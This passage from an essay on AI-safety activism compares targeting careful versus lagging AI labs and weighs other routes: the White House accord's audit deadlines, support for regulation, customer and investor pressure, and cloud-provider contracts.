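In the first two rows the careful lab is the better target, although a concession by the laggard would achieve more than five times as much. The result is fragile, because the two would be equal if the laggard's chance of conceding were a little over 9 per cent instead of 5, or if the careful lab's chance fell to about 27 per cent. No activist can be that precise about how likely Musk or Amodei is to agree to something.

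In the third row, the careful lab is just as responsive, but displacement cancels the whole benefit. If displacement were larger still, the value would be negative, and a high chance of conceding would make the careful lab a worse target, since the activists would be more likely to win a concession that did harm. The case for targeting the careful lab therefore depends more on what rivals do than on how sympathetic its staff are.

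A conditional pause brings no direct gain and no displacement until the others join, so all its value comes from spread. It is worth less than the first row, but its value can't fall below zero. It might be worth more than the table shows, because a less demanding promise should be easier to get. With a 0.8 chance of getting it, it would be worth 1.6, slightly more than the ordinary demand.

The direct gains in this comparison also depend on the demand. If the demand is for better safety practices, it makes sense to give xAI a direct gain of 10 and Anthropic 2, because xAI has more room to improve. The reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. If the demand is to stop building more powerful models, the largest direct gain comes from stopping whichever company is furthest ahead. That may now be Anthropic, but its chance of agreeing would be far below 0.5. The argument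 for targeting Anthropic goes wrong when it combines the high probability of winning an easy concession with the large benefit of winning a difficult one.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the campaign and its effect on later ones. The effect on later campaigns might favour targeting the laggard. A well-publicised failure at xAI might make its managers more receptive next time, as boycotts seem to have done at other American companies, and an easy success at Anthropic might lead other labs to promise less.

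### Other places to press

xAI would be a hard target for a general appeal to conscience, but the White House accord has given campaigners something specific to ask for. By 31 December 2026 it should have an external auditor, and by the end of January 2027 minimum standards for its internal controls. Activists can check whether it has them. PauseAI used this method when it accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises on testing, and a lab that missed the deadline would be in a weaker position than one that had never agreed to it. The demand is cheap, and rivals that have signed the same accord would gain nothing from a refusal. Musk has also endorsed Amodei's call in public, so Anthropic's chief executive isn't the only one whom campaigners can accuse of inconsistency.

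Targeting all the labs together avoids displacement and suits the conditional pause, but it gives up the main advantage of a single target. The public can't easily boycott a whole industry, and each company can wait for the others to move. A few hundred people spread over several offices put little pressure on any of them. The administration brought six companies into the accord at once, which suggests that governments are better placed than marchers to get a joint promise, even though the accord is voluntary.

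Campaigners could use the labs' interest in regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, and that a revised FRONTIER Act in Congress would set a national minimum for AI legislation. Campaigners can reasonably ask a company that calls for regulation in general to support a particular bill and lobby for it. Anthropic would lose much less by doing this than by stopping alone, and no customer would leave for a rival bound by the same law. Its response would also show whether it means what it says. The reviewers thought OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's positions on public policy did not match their stated commitments to safety, so the same demand would suit them too.

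Putting pressure on customers would work best if buyers asked the same thing of every supplier. A university or hospital that switched from Claude to ChatGPT would punish the careful lab and help a competitor. One that bought only from labs with independent auditors would give every lab the same reason to change, much as universities did when they dropped Russell Athletic. Big businesses would matter more than individual subscribers, but they have so far shown little sign of wanting such a rule.

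Investors can file the same resolution at several companies, now that Anthropic has public shareholders, as Alphabet and Meta do. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so a resolution there could embarrass him but couldn't pass if he opposed it.

Cloud providers have the most power but the least reason to use it as activists would like. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and the board soon had to take him back. According to the sympathiser's account of SB 1047, Amazon also pressed Anthropic in the opposite direction from its worried employees. A provider that supplies several labs could insist on the same safety conditions for all of them, which would limit displacement. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build their own models and earn money when labs train larger ones. The most encouraging sign is that Microsoft's head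 of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said in the week of Amodei's second essay that "there is no path forward without regulation". Campaigners could ask Microsoft to include the rules it says it wants from the law in its contracts with the labs.
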